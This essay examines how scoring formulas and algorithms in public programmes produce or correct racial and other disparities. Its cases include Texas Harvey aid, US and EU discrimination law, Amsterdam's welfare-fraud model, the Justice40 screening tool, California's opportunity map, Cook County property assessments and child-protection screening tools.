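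Texas Housers had made another comparison, averaging the racial mix of beneficiaries across funded projects, so that a project for 379 people counted as much as one for 49,315. It found that Black residents were under-represented and white residents over-represented, but did not find that Hispanic residents were under-represented. Overall, the evidence of harm is fairly strong for Black residents and much weaker for Hispanic residents.

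#### Whether later money counts

After the outcry over the first round, the land office dropped the second round and, in May 2021, asked HUD to let it send $750 million directly to Harris County. It did so before the groups complained, and HUD approved the request in March 2022, two weeks after the first finding against Texas. Harris County is 43% Hispanic and 19% Black, so leaving this money out makes the state's overall record look worse than it was.

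But the money did not undo the first round. Even with the $90 million that smaller places in the county had won, it came to about $180 per county resident, compared with $458 per resident in the state-added areas. Beaumont and Port Arthur, two cities east of Houston with large Black populations, got none of the money. The land office's revised plan for a second tranche of aid, worth $1.2 billion, again sent a disproportionate amount to whiter inland counties at less risk, according to an investigation described in The Texas Tribune's *Feds refer Texas’ Harvey funding discrimination case to Justice Department*.

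Harris County may not keep all of its money either. In June 2026, Buckingham warned that it was in danger of losing nearly $1 billion in federal flood-mitigation funds (Groogan, 2026, *Texas GLO chief warns Harris County likely to lose massive flood control grants*). If the county loses those funds, they will do little to offset the earlier loss.

#### The law

HUD applied a different legal standard in each letter. The 2022 finding relied on HUD's Title VI regulation, which bars recipients of federal money from using criteria that "have the effect of subjecting persons to discrimination". When HUD withdrew that finding, it argued that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination, and added that the Justice Department had just removed similar language from its own regulations. HUD's regulation still contained that language, which the withdrawal letter quotes in a footnote.

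HUD also applied the Fair Housing Act's three-step test, though it doubted that the Act covers flood money that isn't tied to any housing programme. It relied heavily on the ruling against the Road Home homeowners, in which the appeals court insisted on judging the whole formula and the whole state. That reasoning partly fits this case, because the findings concentrated on two features of one programme. But the Supreme Court requires challengers to identify the particular policy that caused a gap. It is hard to see what evidence could satisfy both requirements if a challenge to one criterion is too narrow and a challenge to the whole programme is too vague.

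At the second step, Texas had to justify its criteria. Its aim of giving rural towns a chance against big cities was legitimate, and HUD's rules let the state choose where half of the grant went. In 2022, HUD found the population criterion too blunt because it shut out large places almost entirely. The later letter accepted the aim because nothing suggested a pretext. But the regulation requires the defendant to prove that the practice is necessary, which is harder than showing a sincere motive. The split had already reserved $500 million for the state-added counties, where no town had to compete with Houston. Texas would have needed to explain why it also had to divide by population.

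The third step concerns alternatives, and Texas had drawn up several. Its staff had prepared seven ways to divide $500 million among nine regional councils, using population, disaster risk, social vulnerability and property values. Under these, the council that includes Houston would have received between $60 million and $200 million. HUD argued that Texas eventually adopted a less discriminatory alternative when it sent the $750 million to Harris County. That helps Texas defend the second round, but it also suggests that a workable alternative had been available in the first.

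### When knowing becomes intending

If Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, the 2025 finding matters most. HUD based it on *Arlington Heights*, a 1977 Supreme Court case that lets judges infer intent from evidence such as a decision's effect, the events leading up to it and departures from normal practice.

The land office knew, by its own testimony, that coastal areas had greater flood risk and that communities of color were more likely to live there. Members of the public had warned that the plan would steer money away from those communities. The office had the demographic data to check this but did so only after selecting the projects, although HUD had required an assessment in advance. An internal email shows that staff rejected one formula because it "gave a huge preference to population as the main factor". An official testified that smaller communities had worried about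 competing against "the big boys", and that the population criterion was meant to offset this.

Other evidence suggests that the land office was not trying to keep money from Houston's Black residents. At the request of Houston and Harris County, it raised the number of applications each place could submit from two to six. It also exempted them from the usual management-capacity test, which would have lowered their scores because they had been slow to spend earlier grants. An official testified, "We did what we needed to get them some additional points."

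The Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that discriminatory intent means acting at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. The record shows that Texas deliberately favoured rural areas and could foresee the racial effect, but it contains much less evidence that officials wanted that effect. The 2022 finding of disparate impact is therefore better supported than the 2025 finding of intent, although it depends on a legal theory that the federal government has since abandoned.

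### US law at the end of 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). The order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so its effect depends on which laws leave enforcement to agencies.

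The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, according to *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, a National Apartment Association guide for landlords. Residents now have little chance of a remedy under Title VI if a state's formula for funding drains or roads has a discriminatory effect but they cannot prove intent.

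Housing is different, because people can sue under the Fair Housing Act themselves. HUD made disparate impact claims harder to bring in 2020, then largely restored its 2013 regulation in 2023, according to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives. On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed deleting the regulation. This was still a proposal in late April, and HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that, if the regulation were deleted, courts would decide how to judge such claims without guidance from HUD. *Inclusive Communities* would remain in place, but lower courts might apply the three steps in different ways.

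Texas Housers could still file its own lawsuit. The Act allows two years from the end of the alleged discrimination, not counting the time HUD spent on the complaint. If that period began with the awards in May 2021, the group has until about the end of 2027. It would first have to persuade a judge that the Act covers flood projects.

HUD has also changed which cases it pursues. GovExec (2026) reports that memos from September 2025 gave priority to cases with clear evidence of intent, and that HUD withdrew its guidance on disparate impact. Sixteen states and the District of Columbia sued because the memos restricted federal payments for some of the cases their own agencies investigate. They have since agreed to drop what appears to be the same suit, according to Law360's *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes*. Outsiders also have less data for finding disparities. The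 National Fair Housing Alliance says HUD and the Justice Department refused to share complaint data with it for its 2026 report, the first time they had done so since the series began in 1996.

Some states are resisting. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* argues that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws that Congress passed, and that federal and state bans on unjustified disparate impact remain enforceable. It mentions land use decisions as well as housing and jobs. The guidance creates no new rights, but in it the attorneys general warn cities and companies in their states that they can still face claims. California, New York and Massachusetts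 signed it but Texas did not, so the same scoring formula may carry more legal risk in Boston than in Houston.

In a newer case, about credit, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that they are challenging the removal or narrowing of three protections in Regulation B, the federal rule on equal access to credit. The bureau's plans for that rule had included ending disparate-impact claims. If the plaintiffs lose, lenders could have less reason to fear federal action over a credit score that shuts out Black borrowers, unless someone can prove intent to discriminate.

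### The European Union

The EU's Race Equality Directive, which covers access to housing, has a test similar to the American one. A neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for some scoring systems, but it would not cover the Texas formula. The Act does not treat a rule written entirely by people as AI. Its "high-risk" category for public services is also limited to systems that assess whether individual people qualify for essential benefits and services, including housing assistance, so it excludes systems that rank places or flood projects. A European city that copied Allegheny County's machine-learning models for ranking homeless people would probably fall within this category. The city would then have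 to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and the developer would have to check the training data for bias. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a city would need to check which date applies.

Denmark's housing law combines neutral criteria with an openly ethnic one. It assesses social housing estates with at least 1,000 residents on unemployment, crime, education and income. An estate that fails at least two of these tests counts as a "parallel society" if more than half of its residents are immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants. After five years in that category, it must reduce family social housing to at most 40% of its homes, for example by demolition or sale, and some tenants lose their leases. An estate with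 the same social problems does not face this requirement if these groups are not a majority of its residents.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 18 December 2025 that the criterion may amount to direct or indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, and left the Danish courts to decide whether it does. The Danish formula is easier to challenge than the Texan one in one respect, because it explicitly includes residents' origin. If two estates have identical figures for work, crime, schooling and pay, the residents' origin alone can determine which one has to give up its social housing.

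## Can a score reverse past disparities?

Denmark's formula is easy to challenge because it names a group, but naming a group is also the most direct way to make up for past discrimination against it. Amsterdam, the White House, California and Cook County, Illinois, each tried to correct a disparity without awarding points for race or nationality. California and Cook County changed who got what. In Amsterdam, the bias changed direction, and the White House tool went offline two days after a new president took office.

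### Amsterdam's welfare checks

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model to do the caseworker's initial review. Officials hoped it would flag fewer people, find more real errors and avoid bias. They knew the risks from the national government's use of an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud, in which nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, were falsely accused.

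Smart Check scored each applicant on 15 facts, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because postcodes can stand in for ethnicity. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so any prejudice in those investigations could pass into the model.

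Journalists obtained the code and persuaded the city to run their tests on its data. Their technical account, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
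| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. Kleinberg and colleagues' result makes some conflict of this kind almost unavoidable, because the percentages imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had something worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants.

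The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with non-Western nationalities nearly twice as often as people with Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then tested its own caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

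#### How reweighting works

To fix the model, the city reweighted its training data. Reweighting keeps every past case but changes how much each one counts while the model learns. Suppose the records hold 100 investigations of people with Western nationalities and 100 of people with non-Western ones:

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, error found | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
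| Western, no error | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, error found | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no error | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, both groups have errors in half of their cases, so the model is less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with errors. These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions. The designers needed to know each person's nationality to set the weights, even though the finished model never used it.

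Weighting brings the data closer to the truth if investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants, but takes them further from it if those applicants really made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch. The city could not tell from the records alone which was the case, and it admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation worthy" involved subjective judgement.

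In testing, the fix gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the original model had already treated full-time parents worse than other applicants, and the fix widened that gap. The city had not looked at how the model treated parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

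#### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The caseworkers had wrongly flagged the same groups.

Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half of the training cases were "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers used to flag only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the cut-off was probably too low for real applicants. Raising it would have reduced wrongful flags, but a low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias reversed. Some of the change could be due to chance. If there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongful flags. Chance alone could produce that difference of 18 people.

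Accounts of the model's performance conflict. The journalists found that it flagged more people than before and was barely better at finding real errors. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the city's evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The city could not rule out discrimination, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

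In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had told the city to stop the project. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects to stopping because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured. Stopping was reasonable because the pilot offered no clear benefit to justify the risk. But Berkers is right that stopping left the older bias in place, and by mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

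### The Justice40 screening tool

The White House left race out of its screening tool, whereas Amsterdam used nationality to correct its model. President Biden's Justice40 initiative aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. The White House Council on Environmental Quality released the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool in February 2022 to identify those communities. The tool used fixed rules and no machine learning.

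Officials left race out of the White House's climate justice screening tool, although they acknowledged that race strongly affects who suffers environmental harm. They told reporters they did so because projects would then be less likely to draw lawsuits and easier to defend (Costley, 2022, *Race excluded as WH rolls out climate justice screening tool*). Environmental justice campaigners harshly criticised the decision. Legal Planet also objected in *Justice 40 and Identifying Disadvantaged Communities* (2022), but noted that California's CalEnviroScreen leaves out race too.

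#### One threshold was enough

The tool had no weights and no total score. A census tract normally qualified if it was at or above the 90th percentile for at least one burden, such as traffic or wastewater, and at or above the 65th percentile for low income. For work-related burdens, such as unemployment, the second condition was low education instead of low income, according to the National Academies. A tract completely surrounded by disadvantaged tracts needed only to reach the 50th percentile for low income, and land belonging to federally recognised tribes qualified automatically, according to PolicyMap's *Council on Environmental Quality, Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool*.

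So a tract at the 90th percentile for a single burden and the 65th for low income qualified, while a neighbouring tract at the 89th percentile for ten burdens and the 80th for low income did not, unless an exception applied. CalEnviroScreen averages its indicators, so it would probably rank the second tract well above the first.

WRI's *CEQ's Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool Needs to Consider How Burdens* criticised the rule for this reason. According to CNT, a Chicago urban research group, tracts that exceeded six or more thresholds were on average 52% Black and 62% low-income, while those that exceeded fewer were 19% Black and 42% low-income. An agency that put the most burdened tracts first would therefore have reached many more Black residents without using race as a criterion. The tool did not prioritise those tracts, so an agency could meet its target in the least burdened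 tracts that qualified.

A November 2022 revision of the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool added nine indicators, including one for historically redlined communities. That indicator was a clever way to account for racism because it used what lenders and officials had done to a place rather than the race of its current residents. But CNT found that the tracts added by the revision generally had no other burdens. Many of the worst-off tracts had already qualified, so the additions diluted the tool's focus on them. Version 2.0, released in December 2024, kept every tract from version 1.0, according to the tool's *Frequently asked questions*.

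These figures show which places qualified, not whether more money reached them. The experiment was also short. Leaving out race was meant to protect the policy in court, but the White House ended public access to the tool on 22 January 2025, after the election brought in a new administration. Outsiders rebuilt version 2.0 and host it as the *Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool*, so anyone can still look up a tract, but the copy has no authority over federal spending.

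### California's opportunity map

Like Texas, California awards federal tax credits to developers of affordable homes, and it has used points to change where they build. According to the California Department of Housing and Community Development, only 5% of the large-family homes funded with the more competitive kind of credit in 2017 were in the state's best-resourced neighbourhoods. The state began to favour projects in these neighbourhoods, using a map it updates every year.

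The map's scoring function is simple enough to work out by hand. California Tax Credit Allocation Committee's *Draft 2026 CTCAC/HCD Opportunity Map Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists eight indicators:

- the share of residents well above the poverty line
- adults with degrees
- employment
- home values
- maths scores
- reading scores
- high school graduation
- the share of pupils who are not poor

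A neighbourhood earns a point for each indicator on which it beats its region's median, and loses a point if its environmental burden is among the region's worst 5%. A total of 8 or more makes it "Highest Resource", 6 or 7 "High", 4 or 5 "Moderate", and 3 or less "Low". A neighbourhood that beats the median on six indicators but sits beside a refinery might drop from High to Moderate.

Expensive homes raise a neighbourhood's score on this map, as they do when officials rank flood walls by property value. The effect differs because the people who stand to gain are low-income families who could not otherwise afford to live in those neighbourhoods. The map does not count race, but the state publishes a separate layer that does. That layer marks places where at least 30% of residents are poor and a racial group's share of the population is more than 1.25 times its share in the county.

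#### Where the homes went

Rinzler and Alvarez-Nissen (2024), in *How Are California’s Funding Programs Progressing on Affirmatively Furthering Fair Housing?*, compared awards for new family housing before and after the incentives:

| Neighbourhood type | Share of homes before | Share of homes after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Resource | 6% | 28% |
| High Resource | 8% | 16% |
| Moderate Resource | 15% | 17% |
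| Low Resource | 67% | 34% |

California ran two versions of the incentive, which helps separate its effect from other changes over the same period, such as new zoning laws. The competitive "9%" credits had a weak incentive from 2019, and the share of their family homes in High and Highest Resource areas rose from 15% to 18%. The "4%" credits, which developers combine with tax-exempt bonds, had a stronger incentive from 2021, and their share rose from 9% to 59%. The state used the same map for both, so the strength of the incentive probably explains much of the difference. The jump from 9% to 59% slightly overstates the policy's effect, because the share over the 4% programme's whole earlier history was 28%.

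Progress also varied by region. San Diego County and the Central Coast moved a long way towards an even spread, while Los Angeles County and the Bay Area did not. Homes built in earlier decades still make up most of the total, so the overall distribution changes slowly. Rinzler and Alvarez-Nissen estimate that, at the recent pace, it would take 65 years for the better-resourced areas' share of these homes to match their share of neighbourhoods, or 20 years if 60% of new homes went there each year.

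#### Do poorer neighbourhoods lose out?

Some advocates say the points take investment away from places that have already gone without it. The share of homes in Low Resource areas did halve, but these areas still received more new family homes than any other type of area, roughly in proportion to their share of neighbourhoods. Cities made up mainly of Low Resource areas got about as many homes as before, because the state was funding more homes overall. In 2022 the committee that allocates the bonds also capped the number of projects that could receive a crucial point for being in a better-resourced area, to leave room for projects elsewhere.

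The figures show that the state has not stopped building in poor neighbourhoods, as critics charge, but they don't show whether those neighbourhoods get enough. A proportional share of new homes doesn't make up for past disparities, and many residents would rather have better schools and cleaner air where they already live than move to get them. California's stated policy is to support both options, but Rinzler and Alvarez-Nissen found that the state had neither funded nor planned the broad reinvestment needed to improve existing neighbourhoods.

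It is also unclear who moves into the new homes. Some well-off cities give priority to people who already live or work there, which could keep families in segregated areas from moving in. Until someone tracks the tenants, the change in location is good evidence that the points affected where homes are built, but weaker evidence that they reduced segregation.

### Property taxes in Cook County

Cook County, which includes Chicago, had a scoring function that made owners of cheap homes pay too much. The county assessor estimates what each home would sell for, and the estimate determines the owner's share of local property taxes. Suppose two homes must together pay $10,000:

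| Valuation | Tax on $100,000 home | Tax on $400,000 home |
|---|---|---|
| Both values correct | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Cheaper home overvalued by 45% | $2,661 | $7,339 |
| Both homes undervalued by 18% | $2,000 | $8,000 |

The middle row shows a regressive valuation, and errors of that size did occur. Christopher Berry, a University of Chicago professor, found lower-priced properties that the county had overvalued by 25% or 45%, according to Route Fifty's *How One County Fixed Its Broken Property Tax System* (2023). Low-income homeowners of colour were the most likely to pay higher effective tax rates. An independent review by the nonprofit Civic Consulting Alliance (2018), requested by the county's leaders, also found the valuations more erratic and more regressive than industry standards allow.

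The assessor's office could have fixed the problem sooner, because Berry and a colleague had already built it a better model. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Value judgment*, officials under the assessor Joe Berrios first said they were using the old and new models together. They then said the new one had problems, but never specified them.

Fritz Kaegi won the 2018 election after newspaper investigations into the valuations. NACo's *Bringing Fairness and Transparency in Property Assessments* describes how his data scientists used free software to build a machine-learning model that values 1.1 million residential properties. The office also published its code and data. Its data chief told Government Technology that public scrutiny is somewhat motivating.

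#### What the studies found

The International Association of Assessing Officers tested the 2019 values for the northern suburbs against sale prices and found that they met its standards for accuracy, uniformity and equity (Cook County Assessor’s Office, *New Study Shows 2019 Cook County Property Tax Assessments Met Standards*, 2021). In a later study covering 2019 to 2024, Berry found that the office had nearly stopped shifting tax onto cheaper homes, and that every price group was paying within 10% of its correct share. The cheapest 70% of homes paid $1.9 billion less than they would have under the old system, according to the Cook County Assessor’s Office's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi’s Reforms* (2025).

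That summary comes from the politician who gained most from the finding. Berry was not entirely detached either, since the old office had passed over his model. But he took no money from the assessor and used public data, so others can check his work. The Real Deal's *Kaegi credited with fixes to unfair tax system, but accuracy lags* (2025) describes the $1.9 billion instead as the amount the old system shifted onto cheaper homes from 2010 to 2018. In both accounts, the new valuations are much fairer.

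The same study found that home assessments in Cook County fell further below their target. The county is supposed to assess homes at 10% of market value, but the average fell from 8.8% under Berrios to 8.2% in Kaegi's second term. Undervaluing every home by the same percentage doesn't make the tax regressive, because each homeowner's share of the tax on homes stays the same, as in the last row of the table. But if homes are undervalued and businesses are correctly assessed at their target of 25%, businesses pay too much.

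The county often cut the businesses' values afterwards, when owners appealed. *How the assessment appeals system disproportionately shifts the tax burden onto homeowners* (Pappas, 2025) reports that appeals moved nearly $2 billion of tax from businesses to homeowners from 2021 to 2023. Lower-income, Black and Latino homeowners bore a disproportionate share. The total shift is about as large as the saving Berry credits to the new valuations, though the two figures cover different years and owners.

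### When staff overrule the score

An appeal lets an official change a score, and in Cook County, businesses with large sums at stake used appeals most effectively. Staff who answer child-protection hotlines have no such stake in the outcome, and researchers have studied their decisions more closely.

Allegheny County, which uses the AHA for housing, has a separate model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, the tool gives the call screener a risk score, and the screener decides whether to send an investigator. Cases with the highest scores go to investigation by default (*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (2022), an early version of the main study), but the score isn't binding.

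The final version, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), measured how the gap between Black and white children changed after the tool was introduced and checked the result against a further comparison group. The gap narrowed in investigations and, among investigated families, in the county's removals of children from home. An analysis of errors suggests that both Black and white children were better off. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful.

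For a time, a software fault in Allegheny caused screeners' computers to display some incorrect scores. Screeners' decisions generally moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was incorrect. They evidently used other information about the families when they overrode these scores.

#### A randomised trial

The strongest evidence comes from *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment at another child-protection agency. The researchers randomly varied whether workers could see the scores when deciding which reports to investigate, so the two groups of families should have been similar on average. With the tool, child injuries fell by 29%. Hospital visits related to maltreatment also fell, especially among disadvantaged groups, and the agency scrutinized fewer Black children.

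An earlier analysis of the trial found that workers with the tool were less likely than the control group to investigate families it rated as high-risk and more likely to investigate families it rated as low-risk, so the workers did not get these results by following the score. The researchers think the tool made workers look more closely at other information in the file, which led them to children who were in danger. In their simulations, the algorithm alone did worse on both safety and racial equity than workers and the algorithm together.

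Human review does not always reduce disparities. Doctors in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues could also depart from the score, but their choices barely changed the racial gap. Research on other child-protection tools has linked them to closer surveillance of low-income families. Staff seem to reduce disparities when they have relevant information that the model lacks and time to use it. Overrides are more likely to restore disparities when people must request them and can pay a lawyer to argue their case.

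### Why the results differed

| Case | What could outsiders check it against? | Result in real use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Investigators' judgements | Bias changed direction | Stopped in 2023 |
| Justice40 tool | No agreed measure of disadvantage | Effect on spending unclear | Offline since January 2025, except for copies |
| California's map | Where developers build | More homes in better-resourced areas | In use |
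| Cook County's model | Sale prices | Much less regressive | New assessor elected |

When a house in Cook County sells, anyone can compare the price with the assessor's estimate. A crew in Flint could similarly check a prediction by digging up the pipe. Amsterdam could check its predictions only against an investigator's opinion, and different investigators might disagree about the same application. Any bias in those opinions would also distort the test for bias.

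Sale prices are still an imperfect standard for equity, because redlining lowered some of them. Fair assessments stop the county from overcharging the owners of those homes, but they don't give back the lost value. California's points go further, because they change where new homes are built.

Amsterdam's pilot shows why a successful test on past data is not enough. Reweighting had removed most of the nationality gap before the launch, and a city that skipped the pilot might have used the model for years. Los Angeles's new housing questionnaire has so far passed only a test on old answers, while California and Cook County could check what happened after their new rules took effect.

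Publishing code helped people find faults but did little to keep policies in place. Journalists found the bias against parents because Amsterdam gave them the model. The Justice40 rules were also public, so outsiders could rebuild the tool, but no one is required to follow their version. California's incentives, by contrast, are written into state committees' regulations. The cap on points for better-resourced areas may have made the incentives easier for poorer areas to accept.

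A change of assessor will now test Cook County's correction. Kaegi lost the March 2026 Democratic primary to Pat Hynes, who had left the assessor's office in 2020 out of frustration with Kaegi's leadership (Quig's *Cook County assessor favorite Patrick Hynes vows ‘stability,’ detente with appeals board* (2026)). Hynes won the general election in November. He has called the system broken and mismanaged, and promises stable, predictable taxes and bills that arrive on time (WTTW News' *Pat Hynes on Winning Cook County Assessor Race, Easing Tax Burdens* (2026)). He could keep those promises without dropping the model. But if he pursues stability by holding assessed values steady in neighbourhoods where prices are falling, assessments there could become less accurate, and owners would again pay more than their share. His office must soon reassess the whole of Chicago, and comparing the new values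 with sale prices will show whether the old gap between cheap and expensive homes has returned.
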